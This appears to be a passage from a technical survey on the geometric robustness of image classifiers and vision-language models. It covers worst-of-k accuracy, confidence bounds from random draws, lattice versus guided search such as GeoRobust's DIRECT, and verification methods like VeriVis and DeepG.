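| ConvNeXt-L | 97.9 | 94.4 | 96.3 | 85.7 |

For shifts of up to 9 pixels, the gap between random and worst-case accuracy is 22 points for ResNet-50 and about half that, 11 to 12 points, for the newer DINOv2 and ConvNeXt-L. A huge training set doesn't guarantee a smaller gap, since OpenCLIP was trained on two billion captioned images and has a gap of 25 points. OpenCLIP may be at some disadvantage because it assigned labels by comparing images with their nearest neighbours, whereas DINOv2 had a classifier trained on top.

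Much of the remaining sensitivity to shifts comes from how networks shrink an image as they process it. If a network keeps only every second value without first smoothing out fine detail, that detail turns into false coarse patterns, an effect called aliasing. The patterns depend on where the image falls on the pixel grid, so a shift of one pixel can change them.

In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) removed most of this effect from XCiT, a vision transformer. They smoothed the signal before each reduction in size and used a form of attention (the step that combines information from different parts of an image) whose output shifts with the image. They tested the model on all 169 whole-pixel shifts of up to 6 pixels in each direction.

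| Network | Untransformed accuracy | Answers unchanged by a random shift | Accuracy under the worst of 169 shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-Small | 82.0 | 91.4 | 70.9 |
| XCiT-Small, alias-free | 81.8 | 99.5 | 81.3 |

The alias-free network loses only half a point in the worst case, and it does about as well with half-pixel shifts, but training takes 487 hours instead of 69. The shifts in this test are also cyclic, so pixels pushed off one edge reappear at the opposite one, which doesn't happen in a real camera. Michaeli and Soudry found that their network also beat the others under realistic shifts, but its scores were no longer near-perfect. *Lost in Translation* reports a similar limit for an earlier alias-free network whose accuracy cyclic shifts cannot lower. That network's worst-case figure is 87.7% under realistic shifts of up to 9 pixels.

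*Lost in Translation* proposes a remedy that doesn't change the network. A fixed formula scores every possible crop of the image, and only the highest-scoring crop goes to the network. After a small shift, the same piece of the scene usually scores highest again, so the network receives identical pixels. With DINOv2, this raised worst-case accuracy at 9 pixels from 84.2% to 89.9% and lowered plain accuracy by about 1.5 points.

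### Vision-language models

Models that answer questions about images show the same pattern. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) used eight sideways shifts of up to 16 pixels and two rotations, 30 degrees left and 30 degrees right. Wani and colleagues ran a very similar test on Qwen3-VL-2B with a different set of questions. Both studies count an answer as changed when it differs from the model's own answer on the original image.

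| Model | Shifts: answers changed | Shifts: images changed at least once | Rotations: answers changed | Rotations: images changed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 8% | 24% | 14% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6% | 17% | 8% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 19% | 8% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7% | 17% | 8% | 16% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 6% | 17% | 12% | 17% |

The share of images affected by shifts is two to three times the share of single answers affected. The rotation figures probably understate the problem, because with only two angles the share of images affected can be at most double the share of answers. A search over 31 angles, as in the original experiment, could find many more affected images. The GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash results come from only 560 images, and both models are now several generations old.

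Some of the changed answers may be correct, because tilting a picture can change the right answer to a question such as whether a squirrel is climbing up. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore separated questions that depend on orientation from those that don't, and rotated the pictures through a full circle in steps of 30 degrees. Answers to the orientation-dependent questions changed more often, but many answers to the other questions changed too.

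Average accuracy hides nearly all the changes in individual answers, as it did in Saxena and colleagues' tests. In Wani and colleagues' shift test, 694 of 27,944 answers went from right to wrong and 618 went from wrong to right, so average accuracy fell by only 0.3 points.

It is unclear whether larger models are steadier. In the table, Qwen2.5-VL-7B is steadier than the 3B version. Wani and colleagues conclude that size does not help. In their tests, the share of images with any changed answer rises from 47% for Gemma-3-4B to 67% for Gemma-3-12B. But these shares include images with misleading text written across them, which is a different weakness from sensitivity to rotation or shift.

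The gap for small shifts has narrowed in the best classifiers, and special designs can nearly close it when the shifts are cyclic. There is no comparable evidence of progress for rotation combined with shift, because none of these newer studies tests the two together over a full lattice. GeoRobust, Wang and colleagues' 2023 benchmark of large classifiers, uses a different search. The number of queries required may be part of the reason, since running the 560 images from the GPT-4o test through all 775 points would take 434,000 queries.

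## What does the worst of k random trials tell us?

Keeping the worst of a few random transformations takes far fewer model evaluations than testing a full lattice. Worst-of-$k$ accuracy lies between average-case and worst-case accuracy. Where it falls between them depends on $k$ and on how unevenly the failures are spread across the images.

### The formula

If an image has failure fraction $p$, the model gets it right on one random draw with probability $1-p$. The draws are independent, so the model gets all $k$ right with probability $(1-p)^k$. Averaging over images gives

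$$A_k = \mathbb{E}\big[(1-p(x))^k\big].$$

Worst-of-$k$ accuracy equals average-case accuracy at $k=1$, and further draws can lower it but not raise it. The table gives the chance that the model gets an image right on every draw.

| Failure fraction | 1 draw | 10 draws | 100 draws | 775 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 10% | 90% | 35% | 0.003% | almost 0 |
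| 1% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.04% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 46% |

As $k$ grows, every image with $p$ above zero eventually fails a trial, and $A_k$ approaches the share of images with $p=0$. That share can be higher than worst-case accuracy, because a model might fail only at an isolated value, such as exactly 17 degrees, which a random draw has zero probability of hitting. Robey and colleagues likewise distinguish the supremum of the loss from the essential supremum, which excludes failures of zero probability.

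For rotation, the distinction hardly matters. With interpolation, the image and the network's scores change continuously with the angle, so a network that is clearly wrong at 17 degrees is also wrong in a small interval around that angle. The distinction does matter if the distribution leaves out part of the range. For example, a tester who draws only whole degrees will never see a failure at 16.5 degrees, however many draws they make.

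Worst-of-10 accuracy is also the chance that a model is right on all ten of ten independent views of an object. Neighbouring video frames are not independent views, because their angles are nearly the same. Like average-case accuracy, worst-of-$k$ accuracy $A_k$ depends on the distribution from which the views are drawn, so a tester must report both that distribution and $k$.

### How unevenly failures fall across images

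Average-case accuracy alone leaves a wide range of possible values for worst-of-k accuracy:

$$A_1^{\,k} \;\le\; A_k \;\le\; A_1 .$$

Worst-of-k accuracy is at its lower limit when every image fails under the same fraction of transformations. It is at its upper limit when each image fails under either all transformations or none, because extra draws then add no new failures. For example, if every image fails under 40% of transformations, only 0.6% of images pass all ten random draws. If half the images never fail and the other half fail under 80% of transformations, average accuracy is still 60%, but 50% of images pass all ten draws.

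Engstrom and colleagues' figures for standard networks, given earlier, can be set against these limits:

| | One random transformation | Worst-of-10 if all images were equally vulnerable | Worst-of-10 observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.2 | 55.2 | 73.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 60.9 | 0.7 | 20.1 |
| ImageNet | 63.4 | 1.0 | 47.8 |

All three observed figures are far above what we would expect if every image were equally vulnerable, so some images must be much more vulnerable than others. This is clearest on ImageNet, where accuracy on the worst of ten draws is only 16 points lower than on a single draw.

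This could be because the network already gets 24% of the ImageNet images wrong before any transformation. But even if those images failed at every transformation and the rest were all equally vulnerable, worst-of-10 accuracy would be only 12%. The same calculation gives 1.4% for CIFAR-10.

Vulnerability varies a lot even among the images that fail somewhere on the lattice. On CIFAR-10, 2.8% of images are classified correctly at every lattice point. If those images never failed and all the others were equally vulnerable, about 3.4% of images would be classified correctly on all ten random draws, compared with the 20.1% observed.

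Ten random draws also miss many failures that the grid search finds. Worst-of-10 accuracy is higher than grid accuracy by 47 points on MNIST, 17 on CIFAR-10 and 16 on ImageNet. An image that the model misclassifies under 6.7% of transformations has an even chance of being classified correctly on all ten draws, so most of the missed images probably fail under no more than a few percent of transformations.

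The ranking of two models can change with $k$. On CIFAR-10, the standard network is more accurate than one trained against pixel noise on one random transformation (60.9% versus 58.3%) and on the worst of ten (20.1% versus 19.4%), but less accurate on the lattice (2.8% versus 6.0%). Only the difference at ten draws is small enough to be due to chance.

It is also hard to predict from a few draws what many more would find. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) studies the same kind of average for language models that attempt each problem repeatedly. Each problem's chance of remaining unsolved falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average over problems can fall much more slowly, as a power law, if enough problems have a success probability close to zero.

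Images with tiny failure fractions also make worst-of-k accuracy fall slowly as k grows. If failure fractions were spread evenly between 0 and 1, worst-of-k accuracy would be $1/(k+1)$, which is 9% after ten draws and 1% after a hundred. If every image had a failure fraction of one half, average accuracy would be the same, but only 0.1% of images would be classified correctly on all ten draws. A curve that has nearly levelled off between 50 and 100 draws may therefore still fall appreciably with more draws.

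A tester can at least report the curve instead of a single point, without running the model again. If $c$ of an image's $n$ draws failed, the chance that $k$ of those draws, picked at random, include no failure is

$$\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

If two of 100 draws fail, this gives 81% for $k=10$. Averaging over images gives an unbiased estimate of $A_k$ for every $k$ up to $n$.

### What a run without failures proves

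Suppose a model gets an image right on $n$ random draws out of $n$. If the failure fraction were $p$, this would happen with probability $(1-p)^n$. A tester can rule out a failure fraction of $p$ or more at 95% confidence once that probability is at most 5%, which requires

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} .$$

| Draws without a failure | Upper bound on the failure fraction, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
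| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Passing a worst-of-10 test is weak evidence about any one image, because the model may still fail at a quarter of the allowed transformations. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below a small $p$ takes about $3/p$ random draws without a failure, so a bound ten times tighter takes ten times as many draws. A run with failures needs a different bound. Rare-event methods can reduce the number of draws needed when $p$ is very small.

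The formula predates its use on vision models. Chen and Zhou (2008), in *Order Statistics and Probabilistic Robust Control*, credit it to two independent 1996 papers on control systems with uncertain parameters. Their version also covers graded quantities such as the loss. After 299 draws, a tester can be 95% confident that at most 1% of transformations have a loss above the highest found. If ties are negligible, the share above the highest loss found averages $1/(k+1)$ after $k$ draws, or about 9% after ten.

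The bound holds for any model and any number of transformation parameters, but it applies to only one image at a time. If a test set had 10,000 images, each with a failure fraction of exactly 1%, about 500 of them would pass 299 draws by luck. To bound the failure fraction of every passing image at once with 95% confidence, the tester can divide the allowed 5% chance of error equally among the 10,000 images, which raises the requirement to 1,215 draws per image.

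A statement about the share of images is cheaper. Let $s$ be the share with a failure fraction of at most 1%. All of these may pass 299 draws, but at most about 5% of the others will, so

$$A_{299} \le s + 0.05\,(1-s).$$

A worst-of-299 accuracy of 60% therefore means that $s$ is at least 58%, apart from sampling error in the 60%. The tester still doesn't know which passing images are vulnerable.

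### Random draws or a lattice?

For a single parameter, a lattice is usually the better way to find a failure. Suppose a model fails on an image in one band of angles, 0.8 degrees wide, somewhere in a range of 60 degrees. A lattice with 2-degree steps has 31 angles and hits the band with a probability of about $0.8/2$, or 40%. For 31 random draws the probability is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{0.8}{60}\right)^{31} \approx 34\%.$$

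Random draws do worse because some land close together and leave wide gaps elsewhere. The lattice is certain to hit a band 2 degrees wide, while random draws have only a 65% chance. For a band 0.1 degrees wide, both have about a 5% chance.

The advantage can disappear when the failing angles are scattered, as they were in Engstrom and colleagues' plots. The chance that random draws find a failure depends only on the total width of the failing bands, so four bands of 0.2 degrees give the same 34%. If those bands were exactly 2 degrees apart, the lattice would hit all of them or none, and its chance of finding a failure would drop to 10%.

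The 34% comes from the tester's own random draws, so it is correct wherever the band lies, whereas the 40% assumes that the band is equally likely to lie anywhere relative to the lattice. For a given image, the lattice either hits the band or misses it, and repeating the test gives the same result. A lattice test that finds no failures therefore gives no confidence bound on the failure fraction unless the tester shifts the whole lattice by a random amount.

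With more parameters, random draws become more competitive. Engstrom and colleagues' lattice of 775 points contains only 31 different angles, each combined with 25 different shifts. If the model fails in the 0.8-degree band whatever the shift, the lattice still has a 40% chance of finding the failure, even though it takes 25 times as many trials as testing the 31 angles alone. If the 775 points are drawn at random instead, they all have different angles, and the chance of finding the failure is over 99.99%.

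A failure that requires a particular combination of angle and shift is harder for random draws to find. On CIFAR-10, where shifts span 6 pixels horizontally and vertically, neighbouring lattice points are 1.5 pixels and 2 degrees apart. If the transformations that cause failure fill a box of that size, the lattice always hits it, while 775 random draws hit it 80% of the time. If the box is half as long in each of its three dimensions and placed at random within the range, the lattice hits it about 9% of the time and random draws 18%.

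The lattice does poorly on the smaller box partly because 514 of its 775 points lie on the outer limits of the range. Those points are useful if the model fails mainly at the largest angles and shifts, which is plausible for many images, but mostly wasted if it fails in the middle of the range.

For a fixed budget, each added parameter makes a grid coarser. A thousand evaluations allow ten values for each of three parameters, but only three values for each of six. A thousand random draws still test a thousand different values of every parameter, but small failing regions remain hard to find. A region that covers a tenth of each parameter's range has a failure fraction of 0.1% with three parameters and one in a million with six. Ruling it out with six parameters would take about 3 million draws without a failure.

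### Other measures between the mean and the maximum

Worst-of-k accuracy counts a narrow miss and a confident error alike. Other measures use the size of the loss. Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case* (2021), propose the q-norm. For one image, with loss $\ell(\theta)$ at transformation $\theta$, it is

$$\|\ell\|_q = \Big(\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim r}\big[\ell(\theta)^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}.$$

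At $q=1$, the norm is the mean loss. Raising losses to a higher power gives large ones more weight, and as $q$ grows the norm approaches the maximum, provided the loss is smooth. With right-or-wrong scoring, the norm reduces to $p^{1/q}$, which adds no information about an image beyond $p$.

Robey and colleagues use two measures from finance. The quantile measure is the highest loss that remains after excluding the worst share $\rho$ of transformations. Its right-or-wrong version, quantile accuracy, is the share of images with a failure fraction of at most $\rho$, so the $s$ in the calculation above is quantile accuracy at $\rho = 1\%$. The tail average, or conditional value-at-risk, is the mean loss over the worst share $\rho$. It is never lower than the quantile measure and is easier to use in training.

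The most vulnerable image can depend on which of these measures we use. In the invented example below, the model is correct with a loss of 0.1 except at the failing transformations.

| | Image A | Image B | Image C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure fraction | 2% | 20% | 0.1% |
| Loss at failing transformations | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Mean loss | 0.16 | **0.28** | 0.11 |
| Chance of failing in ten draws | 18% | **89%** | 1% |
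| Quantile measure, $\rho=5\%$ | 0.1 | **1.0** | 0.1 |
| Tail average, $\rho=5\%$ | **1.26** | 1.0 | 0.22 |
| q-norm, $q=10$ | 2.0 | 0.9 | **3.0** |

The mean doesn't distinguish frequent mild losses from rare severe ones. Ten random draws almost always miss image C's failures. The quantile measure leaves out all of A's and C's failures because it excludes the worst 5% of transformations. The tail average includes those failures, but it would stay the same if A's loss were spread evenly over the worst 5%, and it excludes the other 95%. The q-norm ranks C highest because of a very rare but confident error, and it doesn't account for the loss at which a right answer becomes a wrong one.

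Robey and colleagues object that $q$ has no clear link to any particular robustness property, so a tester has little basis for choosing its value. The criticism is fair, because $q=10$ has no obvious meaning, unlike a tolerance of $\rho=1\%$ or $k=10$ random trials.

Large values of $q$ are also hard to estimate, because rare high losses dominate the result. Rice and colleagues therefore use path sampling, which starts from ordinary random transformations and gradually favours those with a higher loss. They compared it with plain random sampling on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using mirroring, small rotations, scaling and cropping:

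| Network and method | $q=1$ | $q=10$ | $q=100$ | $q=1{,}000$ | Highest loss found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, plain sampling | 0.45 | 2.27 | 3.69 | 3.87 | |
| Standard, path sampling | 0.44 | 2.45 | 4.64 | 4.89 | 5.63 |
| Augmented, plain sampling | 0.19 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 1.30 | |
| Augmented, path sampling | 0.19 | 0.88 | 1.62 | 1.71 | 2.02 |

The plain estimate at $q=1{,}000$ is practically the highest loss in 500 random draws. Rice and colleagues drew 500 transformations per image, and at such a high power the norm of the 500 losses is within 1% of the largest. For the standard network, the highest loss therefore averaged about 3.9, well below the 5.6 that path sampling reached. But path sampling took 20 steps for each of the 500 samples it kept, so some of the difference may come from the larger number of evaluations.

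A model can score well on quantile accuracy and still fail on almost every image in the worst case. In the clearest example, Robey and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to reduce the tail average under pixel noise. The failure fraction was at most 1% for 88.6% of images, yet a gradient search found an error on all but 0.7% of images. For a network trained directly on the results of such a search, the failure fraction was at most 1% for 82.3% of images, and the search found no error on 47.1%.

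Zhang and colleagues' *PRBench* is less favourable to training for these in-between measures. Across 229 models, also tested with pixel noise, training on worst-case examples usually lowered the failure fraction more than methods designed to reduce it, but it also lowered accuracy on unaltered images. That loss of accuracy may explain part of the disagreement. Robey and colleagues' network scores 93.8% on unaltered images and loses 5.3 points when the test requires a failure fraction of at most 1%, while the search-trained network scores 84.4% and loses only 2.1 points.

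## Which search methods find the worst transformation, and when does finding none prove anything?

For rotation and shift, gradient ascent does worse than ten random draws at finding the worst transformation. It is the most common guided search method, and guided searches should need fewer evaluations than random draws or a lattice because they use the model's earlier outputs to choose what to try next. Methods that search across the whole parameter range do better.

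### Why gradient ascent stalls

Gradient ascent follows the slope of the loss, which exists because interpolation makes every pixel of a rotated image change gradually with the angle. For an angle $\alpha$ and rotated pixels $x'_i$, the slope of the loss $L$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha} = \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial x'_i}\,\frac{\partial x'_i}{\partial \alpha}.$$

The first factor is how much one pixel affects the loss, and the second is how much the angle affects that pixel. The slopes for the two shifts have the same form. Engstrom and colleagues used a step size of 1% of the parameter range.

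The search gets stuck on the many low peaks in the loss. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss of a few random images against angle and sideways shift. For the handwritten digits, they saw fewer such peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient is too close to zero to guide the search.

Looking at a single pixel makes the uneven shape less surprising. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) follow one pixel in a picture of a traffic sign as the camera turns by 10 degrees. The pixel goes from black to white to grey as different parts of the sign pass over it, and the loss combines the effects of thousands of such pixels.

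Gradient ascent works well for adversarial pixel noise, and searches from different starting points tend to reach similarly high losses. Low peaks in the loss are a bigger obstacle for rotation and shift, and Engstrom and colleagues suspect this is because there are so few parameters. This is plausible, because a search that can adjust thousands of pixel values can usually find some direction that still increases the loss, while a search with three parameters has few directions to try.

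Engstrom and colleagues compared 13 networks, and on all of them, 200 gradient steps found failures on fewer images than ten random draws did. One ImageNet network, trained with random augmentation, classified 66.05% of images correctly after the gradient search and 65.96% with no transformation.

Restarting from new random points helps, but it takes a lot of computation. Suppose a search reaches the highest peak from 10% of starting points. Twenty restarts have an 88% chance of reaching it, but at 200 steps each they take 4,000 gradient evaluations, about five times as many evaluations as the 775-point lattice.

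Search methods that estimate the local slope without computing gradients can have the same problem. *Recovering Black-Box Point Cloud Models from Pose Shifts via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Park and Park, 2026) compared search methods on models that label the parts of 3D shapes. With about 300 queries per shape, four methods that follow an estimated local slope recovered 17 to 27% of the accuracy lost to rotation. Random search recovered 53%, and two guided methods that search the whole range recovered 55 and 57%. Park and Park searched for the best rotation instead of the worst and allowed any rotation in space, so the numbers don't carry over to photographs, but the obstacle to local search is the same.

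### What a limit on the slope would prove

A search that covers the whole range needs some way of judging what might lie between the points it has tried. Suppose that the margin $m$, the score of the right class minus the best wrong one, can never change by more than $K$ per degree:

$$|m(\theta)-m(\theta')| \le K\,|\theta-\theta'| .$$

The smallest $K$ for which this holds is called the Lipschitz constant. If a tester knows a valid $K$ and tries angles spaced $h$ degrees apart, no angle in between is more than $h/2$ from a tested one. The margin at every angle in the range is therefore at least

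$$\min_i m(\theta_i) - \tfrac{1}{2}Kh .$$

With test angles 2 degrees apart and $K = 0.05$, a margin above 0.05 at all 31 angles proves that the model is right at every angle from −30 to 30 degrees. Without a value for $K$, these results prove only that the model is right at the angles tested.

Computing the smallest $K$ for a neural network exactly is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for large networks. Upper limits on $K$ are easier to compute but usually far too high to be useful. If the best available limit were 5 per degree, the same proof would need about 3,000 angles.

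### DIRECT, step by step

DIRECT, short for "dividing rectangles", is an algorithm from 1993 that uses the idea of a slope limit without knowing its value. GeoRobust, the tool of Wang and colleagues, uses it to look for the lowest margin on each image:

1. Rescale every parameter to run from 0 to 1, so that the allowed transformations fill a box with the unchanged image at its centre. Measure the margin there.
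2. Cut the box into thirds. Along each of its longest sides, measure the margin at two new points, a third of the side length to either side of the centre. The new points become the centres of new boxes, and the old centre remains the centre of the middle one. The cuts are ordered to leave the lowest margins in the largest boxes.
3. Select the promising boxes, as explained below.
4. Cut those boxes in the same way, and repeat until the budget runs out or the boxes reach a minimum size.

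In step 3, if a box has margin $m$ at its centre and its longest side has half-length $\sigma$, a slope limit of $K$ would mean that the margin inside the box could be as low as $m - K\sigma$. $K$ is unknown, so DIRECT selects a box if, for some positive $K$, this bound is the lowest of any box and noticeably below the lowest margin found so far. A small $K$ favours boxes with a low margin at the centre, and a large $K$ favours big boxes, where the margin could drop further below its value at the centre.

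Suppose the only parameter is an angle between −20 and 20 degrees, and the margin is 0.5 at −13.3 degrees, 0.6 at 0 and 0.2 at 13.3. The three boxes centred on these angles are equally long, so DIRECT cuts the one with the lowest margin and tries 8.9 and 17.8 degrees. If the margin at 17.8 is −0.1, DIRECT has found an error in five evaluations. Next it cuts the short box around 17.8, which has the lowest margin, and the long box around −13.3, which is three times as wide and could still contain a lower margin.

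The original algorithm considers only the box with the lowest central margin at each size. GeoRobust selects up to two boxes of each size in the main experiments, because a graphics processor can evaluate many images at once in little more time than it takes to evaluate one.

At least one of the largest boxes is always among those selected, so every box eventually gets smaller and the search can't stay stuck at a local minimum. Wang and colleagues prove that, with $n$ parameters and $T$ rounds, the lowest margin found exceeds the true minimum by less than

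$$K\,(T+1)^{-1/n},$$

where $K$ is now the slope limit in the rescaled box. To bring the error below $\varepsilon$, the search therefore needs up to about $(K/\varepsilon)^n$ rounds. If $K/\varepsilon$ is 100, that is 100 rounds for one parameter and 100 million for four. The cost grows exponentially because cutting every box to a third of its size in each of $n$ directions gives $3^n$ times as many boxes.

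At realistic budgets, this theorem guarantees very little. GeoRobust ran for up to 150 rounds on ImageNet, and with four parameters the allowed error is $0.285K$. If the margin falls by 1 anywhere between the unchanged image and the edge of the range, $K$ is at least 2, so the true minimum could be 0.57 below the one found. The actual error is probably much smaller, since GeoRobust cuts several boxes per round, but the theorem doesn't show how much smaller.

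### How GeoRobust compares with a lattice and random draws

Wang and colleagues tested a ResNet50 that classifies 74% of untransformed ImageNet images correctly. They allowed rotations of up to 20 degrees, shifts of up to 22.4 pixels in each direction and scaling of up to 10%. The table gives accuracy, with the number of queries per image in brackets.

| Transformations | GeoRobust | Random draws | Grid search |
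|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 58% (667) | 58% (2,000) | 58% (2,000) |
| Rotation and scaling | 54% (1,096) | 56% (4,000) | 56% (5,000) |
| Rotation and shift | 46% (1,187) | 51% (6,000) | 49% (10,000) |
| All three | 46% (1,295) | 49% (8,000) | 46% (100,000) |

For rotation alone, all three methods agree, which is unsurprising because GeoRobust was close to a grid search in this test. It could cut the range into thirds up to six times, which gives $3^6 = 729$ angles, and it used 667 queries on average.

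Guided search helps when there are more parameters. With all three transformations together, GeoRobust reached the same 46% as grid search with about 1/77 of the queries, taking 4.5 seconds per image instead of 251. Cutting each of the four parameters six times would give 282 billion boxes, so GeoRobust clearly searched selectively here.

Accuracy under guided search and random draws differs by only three points. All the percentages are whole numbers, which suggests a sample of about 100 images, so three points may be three images. An image that fails under one transformation in a thousand has only a 0.03% chance of passing all 8,000 random draws, so the images that grid search caught and random draws missed probably fail even more rarely.

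The GeoRobust column is also slightly stricter than the others. It includes an image only if an estimated lower limit on its margin is above zero, whereas the other two columns include every image on which the search found no error. This difference may explain some of GeoRobust's apparent lead over grid search for rotation and shift (46% against 49%).

### Eighteen ImageNet models

Wang and colleagues then ran GeoRobust on 18 ImageNet classifiers, with all three transformations and the same ranges. The search took 3 to 11 seconds per image. The results here cover half of the models and give the percentage of images correct before transformation, the percentage still correct at the worst transformation found, and the percentage that Wang and colleagues call verified.

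| Model | Untransformed | Worst found | "Verified" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 64.4 | 10.6 | 9.0 |
| ResNet50 | 78.4 | 54.0 | 31.1 |
| Wide ResNet50 | 81.6 | 49.4 | 40.0 |
| ResNet101 | 80.0 | 54.2 | 48.2 |
| ResNet152 | 79.4 | 53.8 | 46.2 |
| Swin | 80.2 | 34.6 | 13.2 |
| Large ViT | 83.4 | 49.2 | 40.2 |
| BEiT | 83.8 | 56.4 | 52.0 |
| Large BEiT | 85.6 | 65.6 | 58.2 |

Ordinary accuracy doesn't predict these results well. Swin and ResNet101 are almost equally accurate on untransformed images, but their accuracy differs by about 20 points under the worst transformation found. Training against pixel noise improved Inception v3 by only 2.4 points.

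Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust and that adding layers helps more than widening them. Robustness does increase with size within the ViT and BEiT families, but the trend is weak across all 18 models. The smallest model, gMLP, has 19 million parameters and scores 40.8% at the worst transformation found, which is higher than Swin, with 88 million parameters.

The conclusion about depth depends on which column we use. In the "verified" column, ResNet101 is 17 points ahead of ResNet50. In the middle column, ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers are all within half a point. The ResNet50 row may also come from a different run, since it averages 805 queries per image while every other model averages at least 1,278. The models came from a public library, and differences in how they were trained could easily matter more than depth.

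### Is "verified" a proof?

The word "verified" normally means that somebody has proved the absence of errors. GeoRobust instead estimates a lower limit on the margin:

$$m^* = m_{\text{best}} - \hat K\,\bar\sigma .$$

Here $m_{\text{best}}$ is the lowest margin found, and $\bar\sigma$ is half the sum of the side lengths of the box around the point where it was found. $\hat K$ is the steepest slope between points the search has already queried. If $m^*$ is above zero, the image counts as verified.

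This argument has two gaps. First, the slope between two queried points can't be steeper than the true limit and may be much gentler, so $\hat K$ tends to be too small. Second, the formula covers only the box with the lowest margin found so far. Wang and colleagues state that the limit holds as long as this box contains the true minimum, but the search provides no way to check that it does.

Suppose the margin is 0.6 at every angle except in one dip, a degree wide, where it falls to −0.2. If no query lands in the dip, every measured slope is zero, the estimated lower limit on the margin is 0.6, and the image counts as verified although the model fails on it. The true slope at the sides of the dip is 1.6 per degree. A tester who knew this slope would have to space the queries less than 0.75 degrees apart to prove anything, and at least one would then land in the dip.

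With a single parameter, this is unlikely to matter much. In tests on small images, GeoRobust could cut the range into at most 243 pieces and averaged 244 queries, so it tried practically every piece. For rotations of up to 50 degrees, the tested angles were about 0.4 degrees apart. With four parameters, 1,295 queries are only about enough for a grid with six values per parameter, and a narrow dip could easily lie between those values. GeoRobust's "verified" accuracy is therefore a cautious estimate from a good search, but it can be higher than the true worst-case accuracy.

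H²V, the method in Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio's *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation* (2025), runs a single curve through the whole parameter range, so that a search over several parameters becomes a search along one line. During the search, it also estimates how fast the margin can change. Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio acknowledge that H²V, like others of its kind, could settle in a local minimum and wrongly report an image as robust. They give conditions under which this can't happen, and they found no wrong result on a large set of benchmarks. That is good evidence that the method is reliable, but outside those conditions, finding no failure doesn't prove that an image is robust.

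### Checking every distinct image

One way to prove that no transformation in a given range causes an error is to test every distinct image the range can produce, which is possible because a digital image has a limited number of versions. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) does this with a tool called VeriVis, which relies on pixel positions being whole numbers and pixel values being whole numbers from 0 to 255. Many slightly different rotation angles give exactly the same image after rounding, so a tester needs to try only one angle from each such group.

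Distinct images are easiest to count for brightness changes. Suppose the software multiplies every pixel value by the same factor and rounds the result. As the factor rises, a pixel that starts at 100 takes at most 256 different values, so it changes at most 255 times. Pixels with the same starting value change together, and there are only 255 starting values above zero, so the whole image changes at most $255 \times 255 = 65{,}025$ times, whatever its size. Between consecutive changes, every factor gives the same image.

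Suppose that when an image is rotated, each pixel of the new image copies the nearest pixel of the original. As the angle increases, the position a new pixel copies from moves along an arc, and the new pixel's value can change only when the arc crosses from one original pixel into the next. An image $w$ pixels wide and high has $w^2$ pixels, and the number of crossings on each arc is at most proportional to $w$, so the number of distinct rotated images grows no faster than $w^3$. For a 299 by 299 pixel image and rotations of up to 2 degrees either way, Pei and colleagues calculate that 95,496 angles are enough to produce every distinct image.

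If the model passes on all of these, it passes at every angle in the range. The proof needs no slope limit and no access to the inside of the model, so Pei and colleagues could apply the tool to five commercial image-recognition services as well as ten neural networks. Across twelve kinds of transformation, they verified 31.7% of the images on average. They also found up to 64.8 times as many violations as gradient-based methods.

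The test for classifiers measures only whether the model's answer on the transformed image is among its own top few answers on the original, so the 31.7% is not a worst-case accuracy.

Counting also has practical limits. Checking 95,496 angles takes 123 times as many evaluations as the 775-point lattice and covers only 4 degrees in total. Combining those angles with whole-pixel shifts of up to 24 pixels in each direction would give about 229 million images per original. The argument holds only if the software rounds the transformed image before passing it to the model. If the interpolated values go to the model unrounded, as in Engstrom and colleagues' gradient search, there is no finite list to check.

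### Bounding a whole range at once

Certified methods calculate limits that cover every angle in an interval, then show that the model gives the right answer for anything within those limits, so they don't have to check images one by one. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) describes how DeepG, one of the best-known methods, does this.

DeepG first rotates the image by a sample of angles and records each pixel's value at each angle. For each pixel, it then fits one straight line below the recorded values and another above them, both as close to the values as possible. At this stage, the lines are guaranteed to bound the pixel's value only at the sampled angles, because the true value could cross a line between those angles.

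To close this gap, DeepG calculates how fast the difference between the pixel's value and the lower line can change with the angle. If the value is $r$ above the line at the middle of a piece of the range of width $h$, and the difference changes by at most $L$ per degree, the difference can't fall below $r - Lh/2$ anywhere in that piece. For example, if $r$ is 0.02, $L$ is 0.1 and $h$ is half a degree, the value is never more than 0.005 below the line. Moving the line down by 0.005 therefore makes it a true lower limit throughout the piece.

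DeepG uses the same reasoning as GeoRobust's estimate, but applies it to the rotation rather than to the network's output. Because the rotation's formula is known, DeepG can calculate a slope limit that is certain to hold, whereas GeoRobust can only estimate the slope from queries.

The last step passes the pixel limits through the network layer by layer, which gives lower and upper limits for each class's score. If the lower limit for the correct class is above the upper limit for every other class, no angle in the interval can cause an error.

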